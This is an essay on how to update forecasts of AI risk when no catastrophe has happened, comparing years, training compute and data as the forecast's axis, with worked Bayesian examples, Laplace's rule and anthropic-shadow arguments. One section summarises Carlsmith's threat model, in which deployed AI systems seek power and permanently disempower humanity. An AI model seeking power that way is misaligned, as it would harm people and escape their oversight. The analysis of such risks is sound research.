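# Choosing the independent variable for forecasts of AI risk: elapsed time, training compute or data volume

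## How to update when a feared AI event has not happened

Forecasts of AI risk assign a probability to an unprecedented event, such as AI systems becoming able to cause a catastrophe or actually causing one. Forecasters have to keep revising this probability as years pass and developers train larger models without the event happening. Probability theory determines how to revise it once the forecaster has spread the risk along some scale, but not which scale to use. Years are the obvious candidate, but the scale could also be the amount of computation or data used to train a model. This question rarely comes up when forecasting a person's death, because insurers and governments publish tables of the risk at each age, but no such table exists for AI.

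Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024) criticizes dismissing warnings because earlier ones seemed wrong. If something bad will happen at an unknown point, a careful person starts warning before that point, so the early warnings all look wrong, and by the time the danger is real nobody is listening. In Alexander's example, a patient insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted death at 100 mg. By saying "We don't know that this is safe", the doctor gave harm a modest probability, and one good outcome is weak evidence against that.

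How weak this evidence is depends on how likely the warner said the event was. Alexander imagines one theory in which each new Western weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance that Vladimir Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and another in which the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% probability after three new weapons are sent without a nuclear strike. If an alarmist instead gives a 90% chance, at every election, that the winning party will abolish democracy, a listener who at first trusts her and his own near-zero estimate equally should put the chance at 45%. After three elections in which democracy survives, he should put the chance for the next one at 0.09%.

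Alexander uses Fidel Castro in old age as an example of when a forecast should barely change. If a pundit announces that Castro is about to die and he lives, forecasters should go back to the actuarial table, which lists the risk of death at each age. A commenter on the essay rightly pointed out that deaths at a given old age fall mostly on people who are already ill, so an old man in average health has a lower risk than the table shows. Forecasters can still start from the table and adjust for health.

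Alexander describes a similar series of warnings about AI. In his account, critics of regulation say that safety advocates first worried about models trained with 10^23 FLOP, then 10^24, and now 10^25, with no disaster at the earlier sizes. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication.) Alexander compares these critics to the patient jeering at the doctor. He doesn't name anyone who issued the earlier warnings. When a reader asked in the comments for one falsified prediction by a named person, the essay's main critic there admitted to having no idea where to find any, so the sequence is best taken as an illustration.

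Alexander gives 10^25 FLOP as the training compute above which SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would have required testing, but the correct figure is 10^26. The text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and an earlier version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee also used 10^26. The closest number to Alexander's in the final text is 3 × 10^25, which applies to fine-tuning, meaning further training of a model that the bill already covers. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The error doesn't weaken the argument about caution, but it puts the bill's threshold one step too early in the sequence 10^23, 10^24, 10^25.

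A more serious difficulty is that the analogies assume, as Alexander himself says, a risk that climbs along the scale until it becomes near-certain. The risk of dying rises this way with old age or the dose of a drug, but the risk of democracy ending does not rise with each election. One commenter objected that for AI this assumes the very point in dispute, since everyone agrees that some dose of any drug is toxic, while many sceptics doubt that AI has a toxic dose. Alexander defends the assumption only briefly, saying it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is a reason to think danger is likely at some point, but not to give "never" a probability of zero. A forecaster who does so could not revise that estimate, however many safe years passed.

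### The exchange about the missing graph

The comments on Astral Codex Ten include a way to update on the possibility that an event will never happen. They compare the hypothesis that Castro is an ordinary mortal with the hypothesis that he has found the Fountain of Youth. If he reaches 110, the probability that he is immortal barely rises, because it started out tiny and a few ordinary mortals live that long. It rises much more if he reaches 150.

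A reader then asked how this would work for the experimental drug or for AI, where there is "no standard graph to compare to" and no age by which everyone should be dead. Another commenter answered that one can still write down a probability distribution over the drug's lethal dose, though this takes more work because data on comparable cases are poor. The commenter considered AI harder because "the choice of independent variable is not obvious" and could be time, compute or the quantity of training data, but added that "once you pick one, the math is the same."

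The reply conflates two claims. A proof can settle the mathematical claim that the rule for revising the forecast does not depend on the variable. The claim that the variable is hard to choose is about AI, specifically what drives progress towards dangerous systems and how well anyone can measure it. Forecasters can therefore accept the proof and still disagree about which variable to use.

### The vocabulary, on a worked example

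The axis of a forecast is the independent variable over which the forecaster spreads the chance of the event, which can be years, training compute or data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers split text into tokens, often words or parts of words, before a language model processes it, and they measure text data by the number of tokens. A standard curve is an established table or graph of risk along an axis, such as an actuarial table of deaths by age.

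Compute and data vary so widely that researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The steps from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP and from 10^24 to 10^25 are each one order of magnitude, so they have the same length on this scale, although the second adds ten times as many operations. On an ordinary scale, the patient's last dose increase, from 500 to 1,000 mg, covers half the distance from zero to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, it is shorter than the increase from 100 to 250 mg, because it multiplies the dose by 2 rather than 2.5.

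An example from another comment in the same thread illustrates the remaining terms. A forecaster is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, considers each of those days equally likely, and gives a 1% chance that it will never happen. This distribution, before any day has passed, is the prior. The no-event evidence is the observation that the event has not happened so far. Each day without the event adds to this evidence, and the probability after taking it into account is the posterior. The survival function gives the probability, judged from the start, that the event will not have happened before a given day. The hazard rate is the chance of the event per unit of the axis, here per day, given that it has not happened yet.

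| Days without the event | Survival function | Posterior chance that it ever happens | Hazard rate, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 50.5% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 10.9% | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 2.0% | 50% | 5.0% |

The commenter worked out only the even odds on day 990; the other figures follow from the same prior. For the first 500 days the forecaster has almost no reason to doubt that the event is coming. By day 990 the odds that it ever comes are even, but the chance that it comes the next day is fifty times what it was at the start. Another commenter linked this to *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, a paper on cases such as waiting for a bus, where the total probability of success falls while the probability of success on the next try rises. An event can therefore be less likely to happen than we thought and still be more likely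 to happen tomorrow than it was yesterday, and people who quarrel over failed warnings are sometimes each defending one of these claims.

The sharp fall near the end comes from the deadline at day 1,000. A forecaster of AI risk has no such deadline unless their prior includes one.

### Three events that go by one name

Writers on AI use "the event" for at least three different things, though the discussion so far has treated it only as something that either has or has not occurred. The drug analogy makes these differences easy to miss because the lethal dose and the death occur together, whereas a model able to do enormous damage could exist for years without doing any.

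The feared event could be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. It could also be the arrival of AI able to cause a catastrophe. Alexander seems to mean this when he mentions hacking important systems and helping terrorists, and a system might be able to do such things while remaining worse than people at many other tasks. A third possibility is a catastrophe itself, in which case forecasters must also specify its size. SB 1047 set the threshold for "critical harm" at mass casualties or, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and some crimes by loosely supervised models, at $500 million of damage. Other writers mean the end of human control over the future.

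The best-developed timing models forecast the arrival of very capable AI. Davidson's model estimates when AGI will arrive, given that it has not arrived yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes Ajeya Cotra's model as a forecast of when developers will first build "transformative AI". Neither model produces a probability of disaster, so a forecaster who wants one must multiply the probability of arrival by the probability of harm given arrival.

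Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the risk up to 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still treats the argument as a leading formulation. Carlsmith gives 65% to the arrival step, in which it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each later figure assumes the steps before it. Carlsmith gives 80% to strong incentives to build such systems, and 40% to it being much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith then gives 65% to some deployed systems seeking power and doing more than $1 trillion of damage,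 40% to this growing until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The product is about 5%. Stopping at the trillion-dollar step gives about 14%, so the choice of event alone nearly triples the estimate. A reader who became certain of arrival by 2070, and changed nothing else, would replace the 65% for arrival with 100% and raise the estimate of existential catastrophe from 5% to about 8%. The inputs are uncertain enough that Carlsmith's low and high guesses for them moved the total between roughly 1% and 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

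Keeping arrival and harm separate also shows which estimate the absence of an event should change. If 2070 came without an existential catastrophe of this kind, Carlsmith's original figures imply that the probability that the powerful systems had arrived would fall only from 65% to about 63%. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about timing if most arrivals would not have caused one. Similarly, the fact that AGI has not arrived does not change the probability of harm given arrival.

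### Whether "not yet" is true

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and nobody disputes this. If the threshold were as low as $500 million in damage, it would be harder to tell whether the event had happened, because one would have to estimate the damage and show that a model materially contributed to it. The arrival of AI able to cause a catastrophe is even harder to date, because a developer may have such a model before anyone outside the company has tested it.

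People in the field openly disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) contrasts their views with that of Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still thought AGI was two to three years away, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

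AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, so more testing of Astra would not end the disagreement. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago; Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in 2023. A forecaster who updates on "no AGI yet" in late 2026 therefore has to say which definition they are using. Under Davidson's definition, the failures that Walsh expects would be evidence that AGI has not arrived, and so would a price above a human's wage. Under the definition that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use, AGI had arrived by 2023 at the latest, so forecasters have had no such evidence to update on since then.

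## The updating rule and why relabelling the axis leaves it unchanged

To update on no-event evidence, a forecaster needs a probability q that the event ever happens and a distribution over where on the axis it happens if it does. Let F(x) be the probability that the event comes by point x, assuming that it comes at all. There are two ways to reach x without seeing it. The event may never happen, which has probability 1 − q, or it may still lie ahead, which has probability q(1 − F(x)). Together these make 1 − qF(x), the survival function. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the chance that the event still lies ahead as that possibility's share of the total:

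q(1 − F(x)) / (1 − qF(x))

For the forecaster who is 99% sure of an event within 1,000 days, q and F(990) are both 0.99. The formula gives 0.0099/0.0199, or 49.7%, which explains the even odds on day 990. In odds form, the forecaster starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the event. Going 990 days without the event had a 1% chance if it is coming and was certain if it is never coming, so multiplying 99 by 1% gives new odds of 0.99 to 1.

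The rule can move a forecaster away from the truth for a long time. A comment on *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes a traveller looking for a waterfall, who lowers the estimated chance of finding one with every mile that passes without one, even if a waterfall lies at the very end. The traveller has made no mistake, because the likely small fall in the estimate is balanced by the possible jump. On day 0 of the 1,000-day example, the event has a 49.5% chance of happening in the first 500 days, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 50.5% chance of not happening in that time, which would lower it to 98%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 99%, which is the forecaster's starting estimate.

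### The desk with eight drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, applied the rule to a search for a lost letter. An assistant puts letters in an eight-drawer desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. The searcher opens the drawers one by one.

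| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

One student found a way to get these figures without Bayes' theorem, by treating the 20% chance of "somewhere else" as two extra drawers that the searcher cannot open. After four empty drawers, six equally likely places remain, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore four in six, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is one in six.

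Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and a similar one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 other students. Thirty-five saw that the overall chance falls and 27 saw that the chance for the next step rises, but only 12 saw both, and none worked out the right numbers. In two-thirds of the answers, students held constant a probability that should have changed. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% throughout, and others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10%. Falk and colleagues suspect that the students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it measured what they knew. The students had also learned in statistics classes that earlier coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some applied this to drawers, where it is wrong because each empty drawer leaves fewer places for the letter.

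The researchers then drew the two locked drawers for new groups of students. In one group, 18 of 54 students got the answer right. In another group of 109 students, 56% of the answers were correct. All of these students then failed the bus problem, although it needs the same reasoning with minutes in place of drawers.

In a 2011 online discussion, a commenter applied the rule to AI, starting from a 90% chance that someone creates it between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely. If AI still hasn't appeared, that probability falls only to 82% by 2050, then to 47% by 2090 and 8% by 2099. The commenter concluded that AI's failure to appear should only slightly weaken the belief that it is possible, unless one had been very confident of an early date.

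The result depends heavily on the shape of F. Another commenter kept the 90% but replaced the even spread with a bell curve centred on 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years. The two forecasts agree in 2050 because each places half of the 90% before that year. If AI has not arrived by 2070, the bell curve gives a 17% chance that it ever will, compared with 73% for the even spread.

The chance for the next step doesn't always rise, either. Falk and colleagues also imagine a professor so distracted that she forgets which drawers she has tried. If the letter is in the desk, each attempt has the same chance of success as the last, so each failure lowers both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that the next attempt will find it. The two theories about Putin on Astral Codex Ten work the same way. Each safe step multiplies the odds on the 2% theory by 0.98, so three steps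 lower its probability from 50% to 48.5% and the chance of a strike at the next step from 1% to 0.97%. Lowering the theory's probability to about a third would take 34 safe steps. In the formula, q is one half and F after n steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

### Moving the forecast to another axis

Another participant in the 2011 discussion explained the bell curve's sharp fall by rescaling time. If each year near the peak counts as about 30 years of a uniform distribution, the search has in effect been running since 1500, and 2070 is very late in it. This rescaling changes the axis but does not change the probabilities.

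To see why, suppose that a forecaster has spread the event over years and wants to restate the forecast in training compute. If compute grows on a known schedule, each date x corresponds to one amount of compute, g(x), and later dates correspond to larger amounts. Saying that the event has not happened by date x is then the same as saying that it has not happened by compute g(x), since both describe the same moment. The two statements must have the same probability:

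S_compute(g(x)) = S_years(x)

F carries over in the same way, and q does not refer to an axis, so the updating formula contains the same numbers on both axes. The rest of the forecast carries over too. Once point x has passed quietly, the probability of also getting past a later point z is S(z)/S(x), and both of those numbers are the same on either axis. The forecaster gets the same answer whether they update on years and then convert the result to compute, or convert first and then update.

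The hazard rate, h(x), does change, because it is measured per unit of the axis and the new axis has different units. The chance of the event over a short step dx is h(x)dx. The same step covers g′(x)dx units of the new axis, where g′(x) is how fast the new variable grows with x, so the hazard per new unit is h(x)/g′(x).

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 4% per year and that the largest training run grows tenfold every two years. Each year then covers half an order of magnitude, so the hazard is 8% per order of magnitude. The chance of getting through two years, or one order of magnitude, is 92.3%. After getting through that period, a forecaster who began with even odds between this theory and no risk would give the theory 48% on either axis. If the forecaster measures compute in FLOP instead, the hazard per FLOP falls tenfold with each order of magnitude. It falls because each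 later year's growth contains more FLOP, not because the forecaster has become more optimistic about large models.

### Cumulative hazard

The cumulative hazard H(x) is the hazard rate added up from the start of the axis to x. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) derives the survival function from it by cutting the axis into tiny steps and multiplying the chances of getting through each one, which gives S(x) = e^(−H(x)), where e is about 2.718. Since the survival function is the same on every axis, H must be too. Relabelling divides the hazard rate by g′(x), but it also multiplies the number of units in each step by g′(x), so the two changes cancel.

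A forecaster can even use H itself as the axis. Then g′(x) equals h(x), so the new hazard rate is h(x)/h(x), which is 1 everywhere. *Gone with the Record* (2022) gives the same result in statistical terms, stating that a continuous failure time, measured in its own cumulative hazard, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. A constant hazard defines that distribution. In the 1,000-day example, the daily hazard rises fiftyfold by day 990. On the cumulative-hazard axis, the first 500 days and the last ten each span about 0.7 units, and the hazard no longer rises.

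Every smooth model of risk therefore has a constant hazard on some axis. A claim that the risk from AI is rising is incomplete without a unit, such as "per year" or "per order of magnitude". Knowing that a constant-hazard axis exists does not help forecasters choose an axis for AI, because they could construct it only if they already knew the hazard.

Relabelling the axis does not change q, the probability that the event ever happens. If q is below 1, the cumulative hazard levels off at −ln(1 − q), which is about 4.6 for a forecaster who is 99% sure the event will happen. It grows without limit only if q is 1. A sceptic who doubts that AI has any toxic dose is disputing this total, so changing the axis cannot settle the disagreement.

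The proof requires that g always increases and that the forecaster knows g and uses it to convert the prior. If the largest training run stayed the same size for two years, a forecaster using years would usually count those two years as evidence, but one using compute would not. If nobody knows how fast compute will grow, the axes are not fixed functions of one another, and learning how much compute developers used is itself evidence. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over years and then evenly over compute has made two different forecasts. The updating formula still works on each axis in all these cases, but the answers may differ.

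### Whether survival can count as evidence

If the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to observe it afterwards, so some writers conclude that its absence so far tells us little or nothing. This objection does not apply to forecasts of AGI's arrival, or of disasters that leave plenty of people alive to record them.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that life's survival for nearly four billion years gives "a false sense of security". Even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, any observers would be in a place that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom instead estimate the risk from how late the Earth formed, and conclude that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. They say this limit does not in general cover disasters of human origin, but if their objection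 to relying on survival were sound, it would apply to AI too. Survival should then never change the forecast, because everyone who checks finds that humanity still exists, whatever the risk was.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a numerical example of the supposed bias. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Only one in eleven of the histories in which people survive includes an eruption, so the true probability is 5.5 times the frequency survivors would expect to see in their past. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, likewise conclude that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would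 leave no observers.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations of possible eruptions, and Jill, who has been watching from the safety of Mars. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, so she can treat its survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history, and the only other thing he knows is that he is Jack. That is no more likely under one eruption rate than another, so he should reach the same conclusion.

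The factor of 5.5 is arithmetically correct. If the chance of an eruption is one half per generation, survivors will typically find that eruptions preceded one generation in eleven. But it does not follow that people who find one in eleven should infer a chance of one half, because a world that dangerous would rarely have lasted long enough for them to look. With Ćirković's numbers, life has about an 18% chance of surviving 20 generations if the chance of an eruption is one in eleven, and about a 0.0006% chance if it is one half. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency over a long record is a good estimate of the true chance. He compares this to tossing a coin in front of a dog that sometimes barks at heads. The dog's silence suggests few heads, but someone who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from it. Toby Crisford had made much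 the same point in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using the colour of a planet's sky instead of the dog.

In a comment on a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Will Howard objected to the argument with a game in which a player draws balls from a jar and is eliminated by a red one. He argued that everyone who survives to the final decision has seen no red balls, so they will all think their jar is safe, however dangerous it is. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Dangerous jars eliminate most of their players early, so most survivors have safe jars, and ordinary updating gave them the best strategy.

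Another commenter, Trammell, checked whether the answer depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute. On one view, a person should reason as if picked at random from all the observers in their world. On another, they should also favour worlds with more observers. Trammell compared a theory with a 50% risk of extinction after the first period to a theory with no risk, starting from even odds. On both views, someone alive in the second period should assign the risky theory a probability of one third, which matches the updating formula.

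Lukas Finnveden showed that the two views can give different answers if there are other inhabited planets. His example starts with a 50% probability that the risk is 50% rather than 10%. After survival, that probability falls to 38.5% on one view and 35.7% on the other. It would stay at 50% only if one compared oneself solely with people living at the same stage of history, and neither commenter knew of anyone who had defended doing so.

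A forecaster can therefore put survival into the formula like any other period without an event. For AI, this evidence is weak because the record is short. Someone who starts by assigning a 50% probability to a 1% annual risk of extinction and 50% to no risk should still assign 47.5% to the 1% annual risk after ten years of survival.

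## Why the choice of axis still changes the forecast

Once a forecaster has a prior, relabelling the axis doesn't change the forecast. But no standard curve supplies a prior for AI, so forecasters usually pick an axis and spread probability evenly along it. Two equally ignorant forecasters who pick different axes therefore start from different priors, and can give different probabilities for the same event over the same period even if both update correctly. They may not notice that their priors differ, because an even spread looks like having no prior.

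### The cube factory

Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probability unless there is a reason to tell them apart. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, tests the principle on a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. If we know nothing else about the factory, an even spread over edge length gives a probability of one half that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. Such a cube has a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², and a volume of at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³. An even spread over area therefore gives one quarter, and one over volume gives one eighth. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, uses the same factory to argue that the tricky part of the principle is explaining which possibilities count as similar.

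Converting the even spread over length into volume puts half the probability on the first cubic centimetre and half on the other seven, so the answer stays at one half. The answer changes only when someone replaces that uneven spread with an even one over volume.

One attempted repair spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the quantity. If edges range from 1 to 3 cm, the chance of an edge of 2 cm or less is then log 2 / log 3, or 63%. The same calculation for face areas, with a range of 1 to 9 cm² and a cut-off of 4 cm², also gives 63%, because squaring a length doubles its logarithm, so the top and bottom of the ratio both double. The repair works whenever one variable is a power of the other.

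Spreading probability evenly over a variable's logarithm doesn't, in general, stop the forecast from depending on which variable is chosen. Van Fraassen reports an objection by Peter Milne about a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. An even spread over the logarithm of the water's share gives a 27% chance that at least half the liquid is water, while an even spread over the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Years and compute have the same problem, because if training compute grows by a constant factor each year, an even spread over the logarithm of FLOP is an even spread over years, not over the logarithm of years.

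Spreading probability evenly over a variable is sometimes right. In the eighteenth century Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines, two needle lengths apart, would touch a line. Spreading the probability evenly over the needle's distance from the line and its angle gives 1/π, or 32%, and experiments agree. The angle was a good choice because turning the floor should not change the answer. An even spread over angles stays even when the floor turns, unlike an even spread over how far the needle reaches towards the line. A forecaster of AI would need a comparable reason to treat one year, or one order of magnitude, as equivalent to the next, and ignorance doesn't provide one. As van Fraassen points out, if the problem came with instructions about which variable to spread evenly, nobody would need the principle of indifference.

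### Laplace's rule and the size of a trial

Spreading an event evenly over dates requires a last possible date, which forecasters of AI seldom have. A common alternative is to assume that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and to spread the probability evenly over what that chance might be. This leads to Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

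(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The forecaster in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so an event that has never happened still gets a positive probability.

For the chance of an earthquake or of AGI, someone has to decide how long a trial lasts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial. By Laplace's rule the next decade has a 1/3 chance of an earthquake and a 2/3 chance of staying quiet. Byron treats each year as a trial and multiplies the chances of getting through the next ten, updating after each:

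11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

That is 52%, compared with Ada's 67% from the same ten quiet years. Monthly trials would give 50.2%, and the figure approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

Before they had any data, the seismologists disagreed about the chance of a decade without an earthquake. Ada put it at 1/2. Byron put it at 1/11, because an even spread over the possible values of the yearly chance of an earthquake makes ten quiet years in a row unlikely. They had each spread probability evenly over a different quantity, as in the cube factory example.

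### A rule that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil repair the rule by dropping trials altogether. Let λ be the average number of events per unit of the axis, and let f(λ) be the prior over λ. They require the prior to keep the same form whether the unit is a decade, a year or a month. If a change of unit multiplies every rate by some constant c, this means that

c f(cλ) = f(λ)

for every positive c. The solution is a prior proportional to 1/λ. It gives the same weight to every tenfold range of rates, so the range from once a year to once a decade counts as much as the range from once a century to once a millennium. This is the logarithmic spread that worked for the cubes, applied to rates.

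Suppose that S events have happened over a stretch T. The probability of such a record is proportional to λ^S e^(−λT), and the probability of no event over a further stretch t is e^(−λt). Averaging the second expression over the updated rates gives the chance that the next stretch will be quiet:

(T / (T + t))^S

If no event has happened yet, S is zero and this chance is 1 however long t is, which would mean that an event without precedent can never happen. The cause is the unlimited weight that the prior places on rates close to zero, which no quiet stretch can remove. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success to the record. The probability density over rates becomes T e^(−λT), the chance of another quiet stretch becomes T/(T + t), and the chance of an event in the next stretch is

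t / (T + t)

They get the same result by letting Laplace's trials shrink towards zero length. For the two seismologists it gives exactly one half.

The virtual success is a substantial assumption because it makes low rates unlikely without any evidence against them. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Davidson's model avoids this problem by assigning a much lower first-trial probability than Laplace's rule. The repaired rule also assumes that the event will eventually happen (q = 1 in the updating rule), so the forecaster cannot use it to learn whether AGI is possible.

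Such choices matter less as more events are observed. Sevilla and Erdil compare their rule with Laplace's for earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. With only the last three earthquakes as data, their rule gives a 38% chance of none in the next 7.5 years, and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. With the last 14 earthquakes and yearly trials, the figures are 44% and 40%. AGI has never arrived, so forecasts of it depend much more on their starting assumptions.

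Switching from years to months multiplies both T and t by 12, and the 12s cancel. No constant factor converts years to FLOP, because a year in the 1960s and a year in the 2020s correspond to very different amounts of compute. Switching from years to FLOP can therefore change the rule's forecast.

### One rule on three axes

Suppose a forecaster uses the repaired rule in late 2026 to estimate the chance that AGI, as Davidson defines it, arrives in the next ten years. They start the record in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College established AI as a research field, and assume that AGI has not arrived since.

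On the axis of years, 70 have passed and 10 are to come, so the chance is 10/80, or 12.5%.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the forecaster starts the compute axis at 5 × 10^5 FLOP, roughly the scale of an early neural network in the late 1950s, training compute has since grown by 21 orders of magnitude. Fourfold growth a year would add about six more in ten years. The forecast chance for those ten years is then 6/27, or 22%.

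The forecaster could also measure the largest training run in plain FLOP. Fourfold annual growth multiplies that figure by about a million over ten years, so the distance the forecast covers on this axis is about a million times the distance from zero to today's largest run.

| Axis | Covered so far | Next ten years | Chance that AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Orders of magnitude of compute | 21 | 6 | 22% |
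| FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^32 | 99.9999% |

Fourfold growth is a cautious assumption, because *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth would raise the middle figure to 25%, and sixfold growth to 27%. An error in the size of the largest run matters less. If some developer has secretly trained a model with ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the 22% falls to 21%.

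The forecasts differ, at 12.5% on the axis of years and 22% on the compute axis, only because fourfold annual growth in compute is twice as fast, in orders of magnitude, as the average since 1956. Compute grew by 21 orders of magnitude in those 70 years, an average of three per decade. If it grew by only three more in the next decade, which would mean doubling each year, the chance on the compute axis would be 3/24, or 12.5% again. At a constant speed, years and orders of magnitude would be different units for the same axis. If compute stopped growing, the chance on the compute axis would fall to zero while the chance on the axis of years stayed at 12.5%.

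The chance of arrival jumps from 22% to near certainty because the forecaster counts less of the axis as already covered, not because progress is faster. Both figures assume the same training runs on the same dates. Under this rule, the chance of arrival by 2036 is the share of the distance to the 2036 level that still lies ahead. Today's largest run would be 78% of the way to that level in orders of magnitude, but only about a millionth of the way in FLOP.

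That share also depends on where the axis starts. Starting at a single FLOP instead of 5 × 10^5 would add almost six orders of magnitude to the range already covered without AGI and lower the share from 22% to 18%. Starting at 10^17 FLOP, on the view that smaller runs could not have produced AGI, would raise it to 38%. A logarithmic axis has no natural starting point, because zero FLOP is infinitely far below every positive amount. A forecaster who uses years instead has to justify starting in 1956.

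The forecast also depends on the default prior. If a forecaster were certain that AGI would arrive within the ten years and spread the probability evenly over the FLOP still to be added, half the probability would fall in the last six months, because at fourfold annual growth the largest run doubles in that time. The repaired rule on the same axis gives a 75% chance of arrival in the first year. Plain FLOP can therefore make AGI look imminent or distant, depending on whether the forecaster places the prior on the point of arrival or on the rate.

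Of the three forecasts, the one in plain FLOP is the easiest to reject. Sevilla and Erdil say their rule is unsuitable when the forecast period is much longer than the record, and here it is a million times longer. It would also have done badly since 2020. Training compute among the top models has grown about 10,000-fold in that time, according to Epoch AI, and a 2020 forecast in plain FLOP would have given AGI a 99.99% chance of arriving during that growth. A forecast in orders of magnitude, with 17 passed and 4 to come, would have given 19%, and one in years would have given about 9% for the six years to 2026. The absence of AGI is strong evidence against the plain FLOP forecast but barely helps in choosing between the other two. Using training data as the axis would give yet another figure.

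### Gott's forecasts by years and by births

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used essentially the same rule to predict how long humanity will survive. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the Wall would last for between one third and three times its current age, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

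Gott's argument gives something that has lasted for a time T a chance of T/(T + t) of lasting at least a further t. The repaired rule gives the same chance of another quiet stretch of length t after one of length T. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) applied the argument to our species, which has existed for about 200,000 years. The resulting 95% limits are 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, or a total lifetime of 0.2 million to 8 million years.

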